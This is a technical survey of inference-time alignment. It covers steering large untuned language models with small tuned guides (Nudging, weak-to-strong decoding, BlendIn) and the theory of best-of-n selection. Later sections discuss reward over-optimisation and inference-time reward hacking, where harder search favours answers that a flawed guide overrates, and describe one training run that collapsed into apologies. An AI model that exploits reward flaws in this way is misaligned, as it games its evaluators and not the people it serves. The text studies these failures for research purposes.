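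Liu and colleagues did a similar analysis of logit arithmetic, measuring at each step how much steering had raised the probability of the token that the steered 13B Llama 2 model favoured. In maths answers, the average rise was 0.131 for tokens to the left of an equals sign and 0.056 for tokens to the right. Someone writing "16 − 3 − 4 = 9" has to decide what to subtract from what, but after the equals sign only one answer is correct. On TruthfulQA, the words whose probability rose most appeared in phrases such as "There is no scientific", "is a common myth" and "I cannot provide".

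Liu and colleagues conclude that tuning mainly influences reasoning and style and adds little knowledge. Their results support the point about knowledge, although an untuned model is probably already quite sure of the number after an equals sign, which leaves little room for its confidence to rise. But steering had a larger effect on choosing the right calculation, which is the main part of solving a word problem, so the results don't support the view that tuning changes only style.

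Training on reasoning also changes few tokens. In a test reported in *RAST*, a 32B model tuned by reinforcement learning solved 50 competition problems, and its untuned version was then run on the solutions. At 95% of positions, the untuned model ranked the token in the solution first. Most of the remaining tokens started a check, a new approach or a return to an earlier step.

A small share of tokens can still make a large difference. At 5%, a 1,000-token solution has 50 places where it can change direction. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, found that these places cluster at the start of sentences, on words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively". A 32B reasoning model and 1.5B models with no training in long reasoning disagreed on the first token of a sentence about 40% of the time, but only about 15% of the time a few tokens later.

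They also found that the reasoning model behaves differently from an ordinary instruction-tuned model. An instruction-tuned model and its untuned version agree more and more as an answer goes on, presumably because the text so far shows the untuned model what style to continue in. With the reasoning model, disagreement fell to about 20%, then rose to around 30% and stayed there. A 1.5B model with similar reasoning training disagreed little from start to finish, so the difference in size can't explain this. The researchers conclude that reasoning is less superficial than instruction-following. If they are right, a guide that writes only the opening of an answer should do well on chat and poorly on long reasoning.

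### Nudging: inserting words where the target is unsure

Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024) built the method in *NUDGING* directly on the token analysis. It needs only one small tuned model and replaces words instead of adding logits. It depends on two facts, which they first tested on 200 questions each from GSM8K, MMLU and a set of open-ended requests.

An untuned model is usually unsure at the positions that tuning changes. When the top token of Llama-2-70B had a probability below 0.1 on GSM8K, the model disagreed with its chat version more than 90% of the time. Only 11% of all positions had a top probability below 0.5, but these included over 80% of those that tuning changed. A program can therefore find most of the changed positions without seeing the large tuned model.

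The method also needs small and large tuned models to want similar words at those positions. Fei and colleagues counted how often the large tuned model's first choice was among the small one's top three:

| Family | GSM8K | MMLU | Open-ended requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 (7B and 70B) | 82.6% | 65.4% | 69.7% |
| Gemma-2 (2B and 27B) | 87.6% | 58.2% | 59.6% |
| OLMo (1B and 7B) | 38.0% | 42.7% | 46.9% |

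This is a lenient test, because the method inserts only the small model's first choice, and OLMo fails it more often than not.

The target model writes until the probability of its top token falls below a threshold, 0.4 for Llama-2 and 0.3 for the other two families. The small model then writes up to 16 tokens. If it ends the answer within those tokens, the program keeps all of them and stops. Otherwise, the program keeps only the first word and returns control to the target. Fei and colleagues insert whole words rather than single tokens because the small Llama-2 model often began with "Sure", which the target would complete as "Surely" before going on to a worse answer.

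In one test question, an apple is cut into eight slices. Doxa eats one, her sister eats one more than Doxa, and her brother eats one more than her sister. Llama-2-70B alone added 1 + 1 + 1 and answered 3. With nudging, the answer began "Great, let's solve this problem step by step" and reached the correct total, 6.

The averages over eleven benchmarks, with no worked examples in the prompt, were:

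| Target and guide | Target alone | Guide alone | Nudged target | Large tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 70B and 7B | 33.8 | 42.5 | 57.9 | 56.7 |
| Gemma-2, 27B and 2B | 12.4 | 55.7 | 70.3 | 74.4 |
| OLMo, 7B and 1B | 28.9 | 31.3 | 40.8 | 39.2 |

(% correct.)

The nudged target model beat both the target and the guide on their own in all three families. Only about one token in ten came from the guide, and most of those were formatting marks or linking words. The nudged model also beat the large tuned model in two families, but two of the eleven benchmarks are simple puzzles on which tuning oddly hurts performance. When asked whether a coin still shows heads after several people may have flipped it, the large tuned models tend to answer that the chance is 50%. Without the two puzzles, the nudged model scores lower than the tuned model on Llama-2 (60.0 vs. 61.6) and Gemma-2 (71.6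 vs. 80.6). It still leads on OLMo, but only because of one arithmetic benchmark, where it scores 71.1 and the tuned model scores 32.8.

The nudged Gemma-2 fell short by 11 points on GSM8K and 20 on questions about dates. The nudged Llama-2 lost 11 points on commonsense questions, and OLMo lost 13 on school science. Llama-3 did even worse, and its small guide often scored higher alone than the target it nudged.

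Fei and colleagues also varied the sizes of the two models within the Gemma-2 family. Larger guides barely helped, while larger targets helped a great deal, as the hypothesis predicts. Their experiments with guides from other families show something more. All three guides below nudged Gemma-2-27B:

| Guide | GSM8K: guide alone | GSM8K: nudged target | MMLU: guide alone | MMLU: nudged target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
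| OLMo-7B, tuned | 14.1 | 43.3 | 49.8 | 64.4 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 25.5 | 65.3 | 40.9 | 67.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, tuned | 63.8 | 74.6 | 57.5 | 66.8 |

On MMLU, a test of knowledge, the choice of guide hardly affects the result, and the guide that scored lowest on its own produced the best one. On maths, the result improves with the guide's own ability. Either the guide contributes some mathematical skill, or a guide that is bad at maths also sets out its solutions badly.

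### Weak-to-strong decoding: a small model writes the opening

*Well Begun is Half Done* describes a simpler division of labour, called weak-to-strong decoding, in which the small model writes the start of the answer and the target writes the rest. To test whether openings matter, the researchers first took the opening 100 tokens of a good answer to each of more than 700 prompts, and had large untuned models write nine other openings of the same length. The untuned models seldom started a good answer themselves and gave the good openings only middling probability, but when they continued from those openings, the full answers ranked high on a reward model's scores.

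The small model drafts up to 512 tokens, and the target reads the draft and assigns a probability to each token. The target takes over at the first position $i$ where

$$\left[\prod_{j=i-5}^{i}\pi_{\text{target}}(y_j\mid x,y_{<j})\right]^{1/6}\ge 0.8$$

The left side is the geometric mean of the target's probabilities for the last six drafted tokens. If five of them have a probability of 0.9 and one has 0.5, the mean is 0.82 and the target takes over. If that one has 0.4 instead, the mean is 0.79 and the small model keeps writing. Averaging over six tokens prevents one easy token from triggering the switch.

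The drafting model, Pilot-3B, is a small Llama model that the researchers tuned further with DPO on about 31,000 general prompts, none of them maths or code. The target models had no tuning at all.

| Target (alone → with drafted opening) | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled win rate (%) | MT-Bench (1 to 10) | GSM8K (% correct) | HumanEval (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 2.5 → 20.1 | 5.25 → 7.06 | 82.2 → 82.2 | 54.3 → 56.1 |
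| Llama-3.1-70B | 2.5 → 23.7 | 6.14 → 7.57 | 82.3 → 82.5 | 51.8 → 53.1 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 3.3 → 23.3 | 6.34 → 7.31 | 82.6 → 85.5 | 62.8 → 65.9 |

Chat scores rose sharply, and maths and code scores stayed level or rose slightly. A prompt with carefully written example answers, which needs no second model, reached win rates of only 8% to 10%. The method still falls well short of full tuning. Meta's tuned version of Llama-3-70B reached 34.4% in Zhou and colleagues' tests.

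The small model also writes more than a greeting. In a sample of 100 answers, the switch to the large model came partway through a detailed answer in 57 cases and while the draft was still analysing the question in 33. When the researchers made the switching rule stricter, so that the small model wrote more, the win rate rose. Part of the gain on AlpacaEval therefore comes from Pilot-3B's own writing.

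On maths, the target takes over much earlier. Pilot-3B alone solves 77.3% of GSM8K, and the untuned Gemma-2-2B solves 33.6%. With openings written by Pilot-3B, Gemma-2-2B solved 39.1%. The openings showed the target how to answer but passed on almost none of Pilot-3B's ability to calculate, as the hypothesis predicts.

### Evidence that more than form moves

The evidence from tuning for one task is mixed. Liu and colleagues trained a 7B guide on 88,000 trivia questions and used it to steer a 70B model, which then answered 62.7% correctly. The guide alone answered 55.8% correctly, and a 70B model trained on the same questions answered 63.1%, so steering closed 95% of the gap between the two tuned models. On grade-school maths, the same method closed 49% of the gap. Trivia tuning teaches a model to reply with a short answer, and the 70B model had already learned the facts. Maths tuning evidently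 teaches the large model something that steering with a small tuned model only partly conveys. Steering with the Llama 2 chat pair also left a large gap on the same maths problems.

That gap limits what steering can do. It is also evidence against the hypothesis that tuning changes only form, because if that were true, a 7B pair would transfer the full effect of tuning.

Long reasoning also seems to transfer from small models to large ones, at least in part. Zhang and colleagues used a 1.5B reasoning model to guide a 32B model, which raised its scores on competition maths more than inserting "Wait" or giving it a long worked example did. *RAST* adds to the target's logits the difference between the logits of a model tuned by reinforcement learning and those of its untuned version. The gain for a 32B target depended heavily on the size of that pair. Averaged over six maths benchmarks, a 1.5B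 pair recovered about 27% of the gap to direct tuning, a 7B pair 63% and a 14B pair 85%. The 1.5B pair was run with a different prompt from the one used in its training, which probably lowered its figure. Even so, the rise from 7B to 14B is hard to explain if the pair passes on only a writing style.

Changing only the form of an answer can make it more accurate. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) isolates the restyling part of a model's alignment and adds only that to the untuned model. The model then writes "To find" where it would have written a heading, or "Therefore" instead of "The". These changes lead it to restate the question, work in steps and sum up, and it gets more answers right. A higher maths score therefore doesn't prove that any skill was transferred.

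In Fei and colleagues' test, the untuned Gemma-2-27B solves 6.7% of GSM8K problems when given a bare instruction. Nudging raises this to 74.6%, and the tuned version of the model reaches 85.4%. But in the weak-to-strong decoding experiments, the same untuned model solved 82.6% alone, with four worked examples in its prompt. The tests may differ in other details, but most of the apparent gain in skill seems to come from showing the model what kind of answer to write.

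Critics of the hypothesis, including Lambert, point out that performance on many tasks levels off only after a great deal of tuning, which would be strange if the model already had the ability. In response, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* measures the length of the shortest program that brings a given model up to a given performance. For a pretrained model, that program is often only kilobytes long, and post-training makes it much shorter. Both observations can be true, because a short program may still take many examples to find. The program's length also doesn't show whether it describes a format or a method.

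### What would decide it

If only style matters, any cue that produces the right kind of text should bring the full gain, wherever the cue appears. If the target model can already check a result or abandon a bad approach but doesn't do so at the right moments, the gain should depend on which cue appears at which point.

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, came closest to testing this. They sorted a reasoning model's sentences into 5 to 15 types, such as verifying a result or setting a subgoal. For each type, they trained a vector that brings out that behaviour when added to the untuned model's internal activity. The untuned model then wrote the answers, and wherever the two models disagreed about the next token, the reasoning model's activity determined which vector to add.

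For four models tuned by reinforcement learning, this method recovered about 76% of the gap between the untuned and the reasoning model on maths, while steering only 5% to 12% of tokens. The timing of the steering and the type of step chosen both mattered, which a change in style alone wouldn't predict. In tests on two of the models, the full method recovered about 77% of the gap, and choosing the type of step at random cut this to between 20% and 28%. Steering at random positions recovered 28% for the 32B model and made the 1.5B model worse than no steering.

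Latent skill doesn't explain everything either. On the harder problems, the two larger models recovered only 50% to 60% of the gap. Recovery was far lower when the reasoning model had learned by imitating a stronger model's solutions. The paper gives 11%, but that figure seems to include one model trained with both imitation and reinforcement learning, and the four trained only by imitation average 8.5%. Venhoff and colleagues suggest that imitation teaches a model new ways of reasoning, while reinforcement learning teaches it when to use those it has. They add that their vectors may have been worse at capturing what imitation teaches.

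The signal about when to act came from a reasoning model as large as the target, so the experiment doesn't show that a small guide can supply that signal. A decisive test would use problems that the small guide never solves, and that the target fails even with worked examples and many attempts. One run would steer with the small pair, and another would apply the same shifts at shuffled positions, so that the answers contain the same reasoning words and have about the same length. Equal gains in both runs would mean that style is enough. A gain only with the correct timing would mean that the target already had the skill and the guide's shifts prompted the target to use it at the right points. If neither run solved any problems, steering would be helping only where the guide could already find the answer or where a better prompt would have worked too.

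## Whether a weak guide helps where the strong model struggles

Nudging and sparse steering use the guide only when the target model is uncertain about its next token. The target can be uncertain because many continuations are acceptable, as at the start of an answer, and a small tuned model can choose among them well enough. It can also be uncertain because the problem is hard, for example when it has to choose between adding and subtracting, and a much smaller model may do no better there. A low top probability alone doesn't distinguish these two cases.

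Fei and colleagues note that Nudging's trigger assumes a well-calibrated target model, one whose guesses made with 40% confidence are right about 40% of the time. But even if the target's confidence accurately indicates where it needs help, the guide may not be able to provide it.

### Some pairs gain and others lose

Gan, Li and Luo (2026), in *To Intervene or Not*, tested Nudging on nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. Three small tuned models guided three untuned targets of 8B or 9B, and the tuned versions of the targets served for comparison. The six benchmarks covered maths, knowledge, science, truthfulness and safety. These are the scores on samples of 100 questions, including those of BlendIn, the remedy the researchers propose:

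| Guide and target (% correct) | GSM8K: target alone | Nudging | BlendIn | TruthfulQA: target alone | Nudging | BlendIn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.7B, Llama 8B | 11 | 27 | 31 | 58 | 48 | 50 |
| Gemma 1B, Llama 8B | 11 | 59 | 60 | 58 | 45 | 50 |
| Llama 1B, Llama 8B | 11 | 58 | 58 | 58 | 51 | 51 |
| Qwen 1.7B, Gemma 9B | 32 | 54 | 56 | 40 | 40 | 42 |
| Llama 1B, Gemma 9B | 32 | 67 | 67 | 40 | 47 | 49 |
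| Gemma 1B, Gemma 9B | 32 | 66 | 66 | 40 | 43 | 43 |

On GSM8K, guidance helped every target in the table, though untuned models start very low when the prompt has no worked examples. On TruthfulQA, every guide made the Llama target worse. That target scored 58% alone, while the guides scored 46% to 50%. The Gemma target started at 40%, below all three guides, and guidance left its score unchanged or raised it by up to 7 points. Each score has a standard error of about 5 points, so the smaller changes are weak evidence, but the pattern fits the idea that guidance pulls a target toward the guide's own level.

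A guide's own ability does not fully explain how well it guides. The Qwen guide solved 53% of the GSM8K sample alone and the Gemma guide 45%, yet the Llama target reached only 27% with the Qwen guide but 59% with the Gemma guide. The Qwen guide could solve many problems alone that the combination got wrong, so the guide and target were not simply failing on the same problems. The Qwen guide also failed on all six benchmarks when it guided the Qwen target, which is from the same family.

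### More guidance goes with worse results

Gan and colleagues found that pairs with higher intervention rates had lower scores. The correlation was statistically significant on GSM8K, TruthfulQA and XSTest, a safety test that includes harmless prompts that look dangerous. Results were generally poor when the guide supplied more than about 20% of the tokens.

Their explanation is that the guide's errors cascade. If the guide writes a plus sign where the solution needs a minus, the next line no longer fits the problem, so the target's predictions become uncertain again and the program calls the guide again. In their illustration, an unreliable guide supplies 28% of the tokens and the answer is wrong, while a reliable one supplies 12% and the answer is right.

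A simple calculation illustrates how fast the number of interventions could grow. Suppose the target would be unsure at 10 places in an answer, and each bad suggestion creates two more. If one suggestion in ten is bad, the expected total is $10/(1-0.1\times2)=12.5$ interventions. If three in ten are bad, it is $10/(1-0.3\times2)=25$. On this account, a high intervention rate is a symptom of bad guidance, which is how Gan and colleagues interpret it.

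Some independent evidence suggests that strong models recover poorly from foreign text. In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2025) interrupted 15 reasoning models partway through maths problems that they could solve, and inserted reasoning about a different problem. On average, the models reached the right answer 74.9% of the time. AM-Thinking-32B, the best model on ordinary maths benchmarks, recovered only 33.4% of the time, while the much weaker Qwen3-1.7B recovered 98.4% of the time. But the inserted passages were long, and a single wrong word from a guide should be easier to ignore.

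### Other causes that fit the correlation

Each correlation uses nine pairs, from only three guides and three targets, so one guide family with bad results could produce most of the trend. The Qwen-guided pairs had both high intervention rates and poor scores.

Difficulty is another possible explanation. On a harder benchmark, the target will be unsure more often and score lower, whatever the guide does. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, show how easily difficulty can mislead in the reverse arrangement, where a small model passes hard questions to a large one. On synthetic arithmetic, a rule based only on the number of digits and operations in the question did as well as disagreement among the small model's sampled answers, which had seemed an excellent warning sign. Gan and colleagues ran no comparable control for difficulty.

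The Qwen guides may also have failed because the model kept writing after it reached the right answer. This happened in a later paper, *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (Gan, Li and Luo, 2026), which used four general-purpose guides of 8B or 9B to steer Mathstral-7B, a model specialised in maths. Alone, Mathstral solved 79.0% of GSM8K. With guides from Llama, Gemma and Mistral it solved about 76%, but with Qwen3-8B it solved 27.7%. Of the wrong answers with Qwen, 84.8% contained the right number, but the model had continued writing and ended on a different one, which the scoring program took as its answer.

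The researchers' explanation is that the guide overrides the target's decision to stop. That is hard to reconcile with a rule that uses the guide only when the target is unsure, because a model that has finished is usually confident about stopping. Their measure counts outputs that continue after a stop marker, so part of the problem may be software that doesn't recognise another model family's marker. Either way, text that continues past the answer could lower the score and give the guide more chances to intervene, even if the guide made no wrong suggestions about the maths.

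Changing the threshold for one pair of models is a cleaner test than comparing different pairs, because only the intervention rate changes and the models stay the same. Fei and colleagues found that Nudging worked well at every threshold from 0.2 to 0.5, even as the rate rose steadily. With the value models in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, the best rate was often well above 20%, though those guides can't insert a word the target finds very unlikely. The same paper reports that harmful prompts make a target uncertain more often, so a fixed threshold steers more tokens on safety tests than on ordinary requests. Either the task or a bad guide could therefore push a pair over a universal 20% limit.

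### Limiting guidance, and matching vocabularies

Limiting guidance lowered accuracy on GSM8K. When Gan and colleagues had the program reject all guidance once the rate passed 15%, accuracy fell from 27% to 25% for the Qwen–Llama pair and from 54% to 46% for the Qwen–Gemma pair. It fell from 67% to 58% even for the Llama 1B guide with the Gemma target, where the guidance rate averaged about 10%. This is a poor test of whether too much guidance caused the damage, because the limit discards good suggestions along with bad ones. It also probably rejects the most guidance at the start of an answer, where guidance tends to cluster and a few guided words are already a large share of the text.

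They also checked whether mismatched vocabularies explain the failures by measuring how often the guide's token was among the target's 50 most probable. The correlation with performance was at most 0.25 in size on any benchmark, and at most 0.35 under a stricter measure. But with nine pairs, a correlation must exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant, so the test could have missed a moderate effect.

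Differences between two models' vocabularies can also cause errors when their predictions are combined. *When to Ensemble* (Yun, Ki and colleagues, 2025) averaged the predictions of two models of similar strength, Qwen2.5-7B and InternLM3-8B. The combined output can stop partway through a word that one of the models encodes only as a single token, which is the problem ByteSampler was built to avoid. On MATH-500, the better model scored 74.8% alone, but averaging at every token lowered accuracy to 59.6%. Combining predictions only where both models' tokens ended at the same place and the models did not already agree raised it to 77.6%. Nudging reduces the problem by inserting whole words, but BlendIn chooses single tokens.

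### Blending the two predictions by confidence

BlendIn replaces Nudging's all-or-nothing substitution with a weighted average. When the target's top probability is below 0.4, the program computes a weight for the guide:

$$\alpha=\frac{\hat p_g}{\hat p_b+\hat p_g}+0.1\,P_b(t_g)$$

Here $\hat p_g$ and $\hat p_b$ are the top probabilities of the guide and the target, and $P_b(t_g)$ is the target's probability for the guide's most probable token. The program caps $\alpha$ at 1, computes $\alpha P_g+(1-\alpha)P_b$ for every token, and selects the token with the highest result.

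Suppose the target gives its top token a probability of 0.3, the guide gives its own top token 0.6, and the target gives the guide's top token 0.2. Then $\alpha=0.6/0.9+0.1\times0.2\approx0.69$. The guide's top token gets $0.69\times0.6+0.31\times0.2\approx0.48$. The target's top token gets at most 0.37, even if the guide puts all its remaining probability on it. The program therefore picks the guide's top token.

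When the guide is unsure, the blended distribution can still favor the target's choice. For example, if the guide gives its own choice a probability of 0.30 and the target's choice 0.25, while the target gives those tokens 0.05 and 0.38, the guide's weight is about 0.45. The blended probabilities are then 0.16 for the guide's choice and 0.32 for the target's.

On the samples of 100 questions, BlendIn beat Nudging mostly on the pairs with high intervention rates. The headline improvement of 50% is a rise from 10 to 15 correct answers on XSTest, with the Llama 1B guide and the Gemma target. On TruthfulQA, the Llama target scored higher with BlendIn than with Nudging for two of the three guides, but still 7 to 8 points lower than it did alone.

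BlendIn's gains over Nudging almost vanished when Gan and colleagues ran three pairs on the full test sets. The two methods had the same score to the nearest point in six of the nine comparisons, and BlendIn led by 1 or 2 points in the other three, within the margin of error. Some of the figures also conflict. Nudging with the Llama 1B guide and the Gemma target scored 10% on the XSTest sample and 90% on the full set, a gap far too large to be chance, so the two runs probably scored answers differently. With the Qwen–Llama pair and default settings, BlendIn solved 29% of GSM8K in the main results but 12% in the experiment that varied the settings.

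### A guide that is confident and wrong

The formula suggests why blending changes so little. Consider the worst case for the guide's choice, in which the target gives it no probability and the guide puts all its remaining probability on the target's favourite. Leaving out the small bonus term, which only favours the guide, its choice wins if

$$\hat p_g^2>\hat p_g(1-\hat p_g)+\hat p_b^2$$

With $\hat p_b$ at its limit of 0.4, this holds whenever $\hat p_g$ is above about 0.63. If the guide is more confident than that, its choice wins at every token where the program consults it, as in a single-token version of Nudging. A confident but wrong guide therefore defeats the rule. For example, if the guide gives a wrong token 0.95 and the target gives the right one 0.35, the wrong token wins by at least five to one.

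Whether this happens often depends on how well a small model's confidence tracks its accuracy. *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Mudgal, 2026) tested models of 360 million to 1 billion weights on short-answer questions. In 32 of 35 combinations of models and datasets, the average token entropy was close to zero for both right and wrong answers. These entropies may be too low. In one example, a Qwen model answered D with zero entropy, but five further attempts gave D, A, B, D and C, which would not happen if the entropy were really zero. Repeated sampling did not always reveal errors either. Gemma-3-1B, the model Gan and colleagues used as a guide, often gave the same wrong answer every time.

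On synthetic arithmetic, Pishehvar and colleagues found that token confidence predicted a small model's mistakes worse than chance in four measurements. But on multiple-choice commonsense questions, Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *Harnessing Consistency for Robust Test-Time LLM Ensemble* that lower entropy went with correct answers. Confidence can therefore help predict accuracy, but a rule that relies on it needs checking on each task.

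### Other ways to decide when to listen

Gan and colleagues tried a stricter filter that accepted the guide's token only if it was among the target's top candidates and the guide was more confident than the target. On GSM8K, this lowered the Gemma pair's score from 66% with Nudging to 41%, and the Llama pair's from 58% to 45%. Much of the useful guidance apparently consists of tokens outside the target's top candidates, so agreement with the target is a poor test of whether a suggestion is useful.

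Zeng and colleagues weight each model by its agreement with the others, divided by its entropy. On trivia questions, a simple averaging method scored 67.5% with two models and 59.6% with three. Adding the weights raised the three-model score to 72.9%, but the best of the three models scored 72.1% alone, so the weights mostly recovered what averaging had lost.

A gate based on the target's uncertainty also misses harm that the target produces confidently. The method in *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* instead checks the target's internal activity after its first few tokens and steers that activity if it resembles the activity seen in earlier unsafe answers. With this method, a code model's rate of insecure programs fell from 18% to 14%, compared with 17% under Nudging and 18% under BlendIn. The guide was as large as the target, so this result doesn't show that a much smaller guide would work.

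Some direct evidence supports the worry that small and large models fail alike. *CritICL* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini to label the mistakes that Qwen models of 1.5B to 72B made on maths problems, and found similar kinds of mistakes in similar proportions at every size. This doesn't show that the models fail on the same problems or at the same tokens. The small models' mistakes still helped the 72B model when GPT-4o-mini's criticisms were added. With these as examples in its prompt, the 72B model averaged 59.2% on five maths benchmarks, compared with 56.3% with five ordinary worked examples.

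Even a stronger guide may not help a model with problems it almost never solves alone. Li and Goyal gave ten models the opening of a stronger model's correct solution to maths problems that each model had solved at most once in eight attempts. On the problems that were this hard for all ten, no model solved more than 9.2% with this help.

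## Whether searching harder against a weak guide backfires

A guide can misjudge a single token, as in nudging, and it can also misjudge which of many answers is best. Sampling more candidates or steering more strongly almost always raises the guide's own score, but the guide only approximates what people want, so a harder search also finds more of the answers it overrates. Supporters of search reply that a moderate amount improves real quality, and that a small model can judge answers it could not write. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), despite its title, supports the second point with a proof. An implicit reward compares an answer's probability before and after tuning, so it can separate right answers from wrong ones even if tuning only raises a right answer's probability from one in a billion to two in a billion.

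### How the top-scoring answer becomes a bad one

Suppose 99% of a target's answers have a true quality spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the guide scores them exactly right. The other 1% have a true quality of 0, but the guide scores them 1.1 because it overrates some feature they contain. Best-of-n then returns a worthless answer whenever the n samples include one, and the returned answer's true quality averages $0.99^n\times n/(n+1)$.

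| Candidates (n) | Chance of returning a worthless answer | Average guide score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| 16 | 15% | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| 64 | 47% | 1.04 | 0.52 |
| 256 | 92% | 1.09 | 0.08 |

Even when the guide is right about 99 answers in 100, choosing among ten candidates is no better than choosing among nine. You can't tell from the guide's score when adding candidates stops helping.

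*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a similar case in a training run. The reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies, and the model in training produced more and more such answers until the run collapsed.

Not every error in a guide makes harder search backfire. Gao and colleagues consider a guide whose score is the true quality plus random noise. If quality and noise are both normally distributed with the same variance, an answer that scores two points above average is on average one point better. The score overstates the gain, but higher-scoring answers are still better on average. Quality falls only if the guide is systematically wrong about the answers that hard selection favours. In their example, longer answers were always better in the training data, so the guide may keep rewarding length past the point where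 it helps. Weight extrapolation can go wrong in the same way.

### When quality rises and then falls

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, set out to prove that this pattern is general. They replace each answer's guide score with its percentile $u$ among the target's answers, which loses nothing for best-of-n because only the ranking matters. The best of n answers has a percentile with density $n\,u^{n-1}$, so its average true quality is

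$$f(n)=\int_0^1 r(u)\;n\,u^{n-1}\,du$$

where $r(u)$ is the average true quality of answers at percentile $u$. The theorem assumes that this quality is bounded and that searching harder always shifts probability toward higher-scored answers in a smooth, regular way. Best-of-n meets the second condition, and so does a variant that draws the number of candidates at random. The conclusion is that $f$ changes direction at most once.

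That leaves four possible shapes. True quality can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. The second is only one of the four cases the paper lists, although the paper calls it inevitable. With many candidates, quality depends on the very top of the guide's ranking. If the answers the guide scores highest really are better than those it scores just below them, quality keeps rising.

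The theorem is also too broad as stated. Suppose a target's answers are good only if the guide ranks them between the 40th and 60th percentiles or between the 98th and 99th. The chance that the highest-ranked of n candidates falls between percentiles $a$ and $b$ is $b^n-a^n$, so the chance of a good answer is 21% with one candidate, 22% with two, 9% with eight, 25% with 70 and 5% with 300. It rises and falls twice. The proof wrongly applies a standard result about averages of a fixed function to a function that changes with n. The standard result does cover the case people worry about, where $r(u)$ rises and then falls once. In that case, $f(n)$ can turn at most once.

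### Choosing how hard to select

If quality has a single peak, a developer can look for it. Khalaf and colleagues' method, HedgeTune, starts from a sample of answers that have both a guide score and a score from a more trusted source, such as a strong judge model or a reward model too expensive to run every time. It converts the guide's scores to percentiles and solves for the n at which true quality stops rising:

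$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,(1+n\ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du=0$$

In the paper's toy example, $r(u)$ is proportional to $u^{12}(1-u)$, so the best answers sit at about the 92nd percentile. On a scale where those answers score 1, average quality is 0.19 with one candidate, 0.68 with 12 or 13, and 0.32 with 80. The equation gives a maximum at $n=\sqrt{156}\approx12.5$ candidates.

HedgeTune can also tune soft best-of-n, which draws n candidates and picks one at random with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda s}$, where $s$ is the guide's score. At $\lambda=0$ the guide has no influence, and at very large $\lambda$ the rule becomes ordinary best-of-n.

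In the first experiment, a 1.4B model wrote 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post. The guide's score matched the true score except among the top 5% to 20% of summaries, which it ranked in reverse order by design. True quality rose and then fell as the search got harder, which this setup guaranteed. With only the top 5% reversed, soft selection with a well-chosen $\lambda$ did about 10% better than best-of-n from roughly 50 candidates upward.

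The second experiment is closer to real use. The target, a 1.4B model with supervised fine-tuning, wrote 12,600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. The guides were reward models with 44 million weights, about 32 times smaller, trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labelled by a larger reward model that served as the standard for true quality. In half of the set-ups, the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels at random to imitate disagreement among human raters. Over-optimisation appeared even though the researchers had not built it in. With a suitable n or $\lambda$, true quality reached its peak and the later fall was avoided. Where higher guide scores went with lower true quality from the start, the best choice was not to select at all.

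The remedy needs trusted scores, and if the trusted scorer shares the guide's bias toward, say, long answers, the recommended number of candidates will be too high. That number holds only for one guide, one target and one mix of prompts. The method also assumes a single peak, which the theorem doesn't fully guarantee, so it would be safer to compute $f(n)$ for every n from the same sample and look at the whole curve. Khalaf and colleagues report that the guarantee doesn't extend to soft best-of-n, where the calculation can also become numerically unstable. None of this theory covers chunk-level beam search, which selects among unfinished texts.

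A guide's accuracy on a fixed test is a poor substitute for this kind of calibration. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained story-writing models against judge models and rated the stories with a separate 32B judge. A 4B judge saved partway through its training, when it was 79.2% accurate, produced better story-writing models than a later version that was 82.3% accurate. The separate judge also missed flaws, as it gave high ratings to one set-up in which 94% of the stories opened with the same line.

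### How far best-of-n can drift

Best-of-n has a built-in brake, because every answer it returns is one the target wrote. Researchers measure how far selection moves the target from its usual behaviour by the KL divergence between the selected answers and ordinary ones. For years they used the formula

$$\mathrm{KL}=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

An ordinary answer's percentile $u$ has density 1 and the selected answer's has density $n\,u^{n-1}$, so the divergence between them is the average of $\log n+(n-1)\log u$ over selected answers. The average of $\log u$ for the best of n is $-1/n$, which gives $\log n-(n-1)/n$. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.64 nats at n = 4, about 1.84 at n = 16 and 5.9 at n = 1,000.

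Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this formula gives an upper bound on the drift, not its exact value. If a target can give only two answers, each with probability one half, the drift cannot exceed $\log 2\approx0.69$, however many samples one draws. The bound is nearly exact when the same answer is unlikely to come up twice. If no answer has a probability above one in a million, the true drift at n = 16 is within 0.0005 nats of the formula. Long answers usually meet that condition.

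Beirami and colleagues also show that the selected answer beats an ordinary one, by the guide's own score, at most $n/(n+1)$ of the time. Most of the available gain therefore comes at small n. Raising n from 16 to 64 lifts the limit only from 94% to 98%, while the drift bound grows from 1.84 to 3.17 nats.

Gao and colleagues found that drift predicts true quality well under best-of-n. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the gain in gold score followed

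$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\,d)$$

for constants $a$ and $b$ that depend on the guide. They settled on this formula using up to 1,000 candidates, then tested it with 60,000. The gain peaks at $d=a/2b$ and is gone at twice that distance, which means four times the drift. If quality peaked at 11 candidates (1.5 nats), the whole gain would be gone at about 1,100 (6 nats). Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, so quality fell more slowly.

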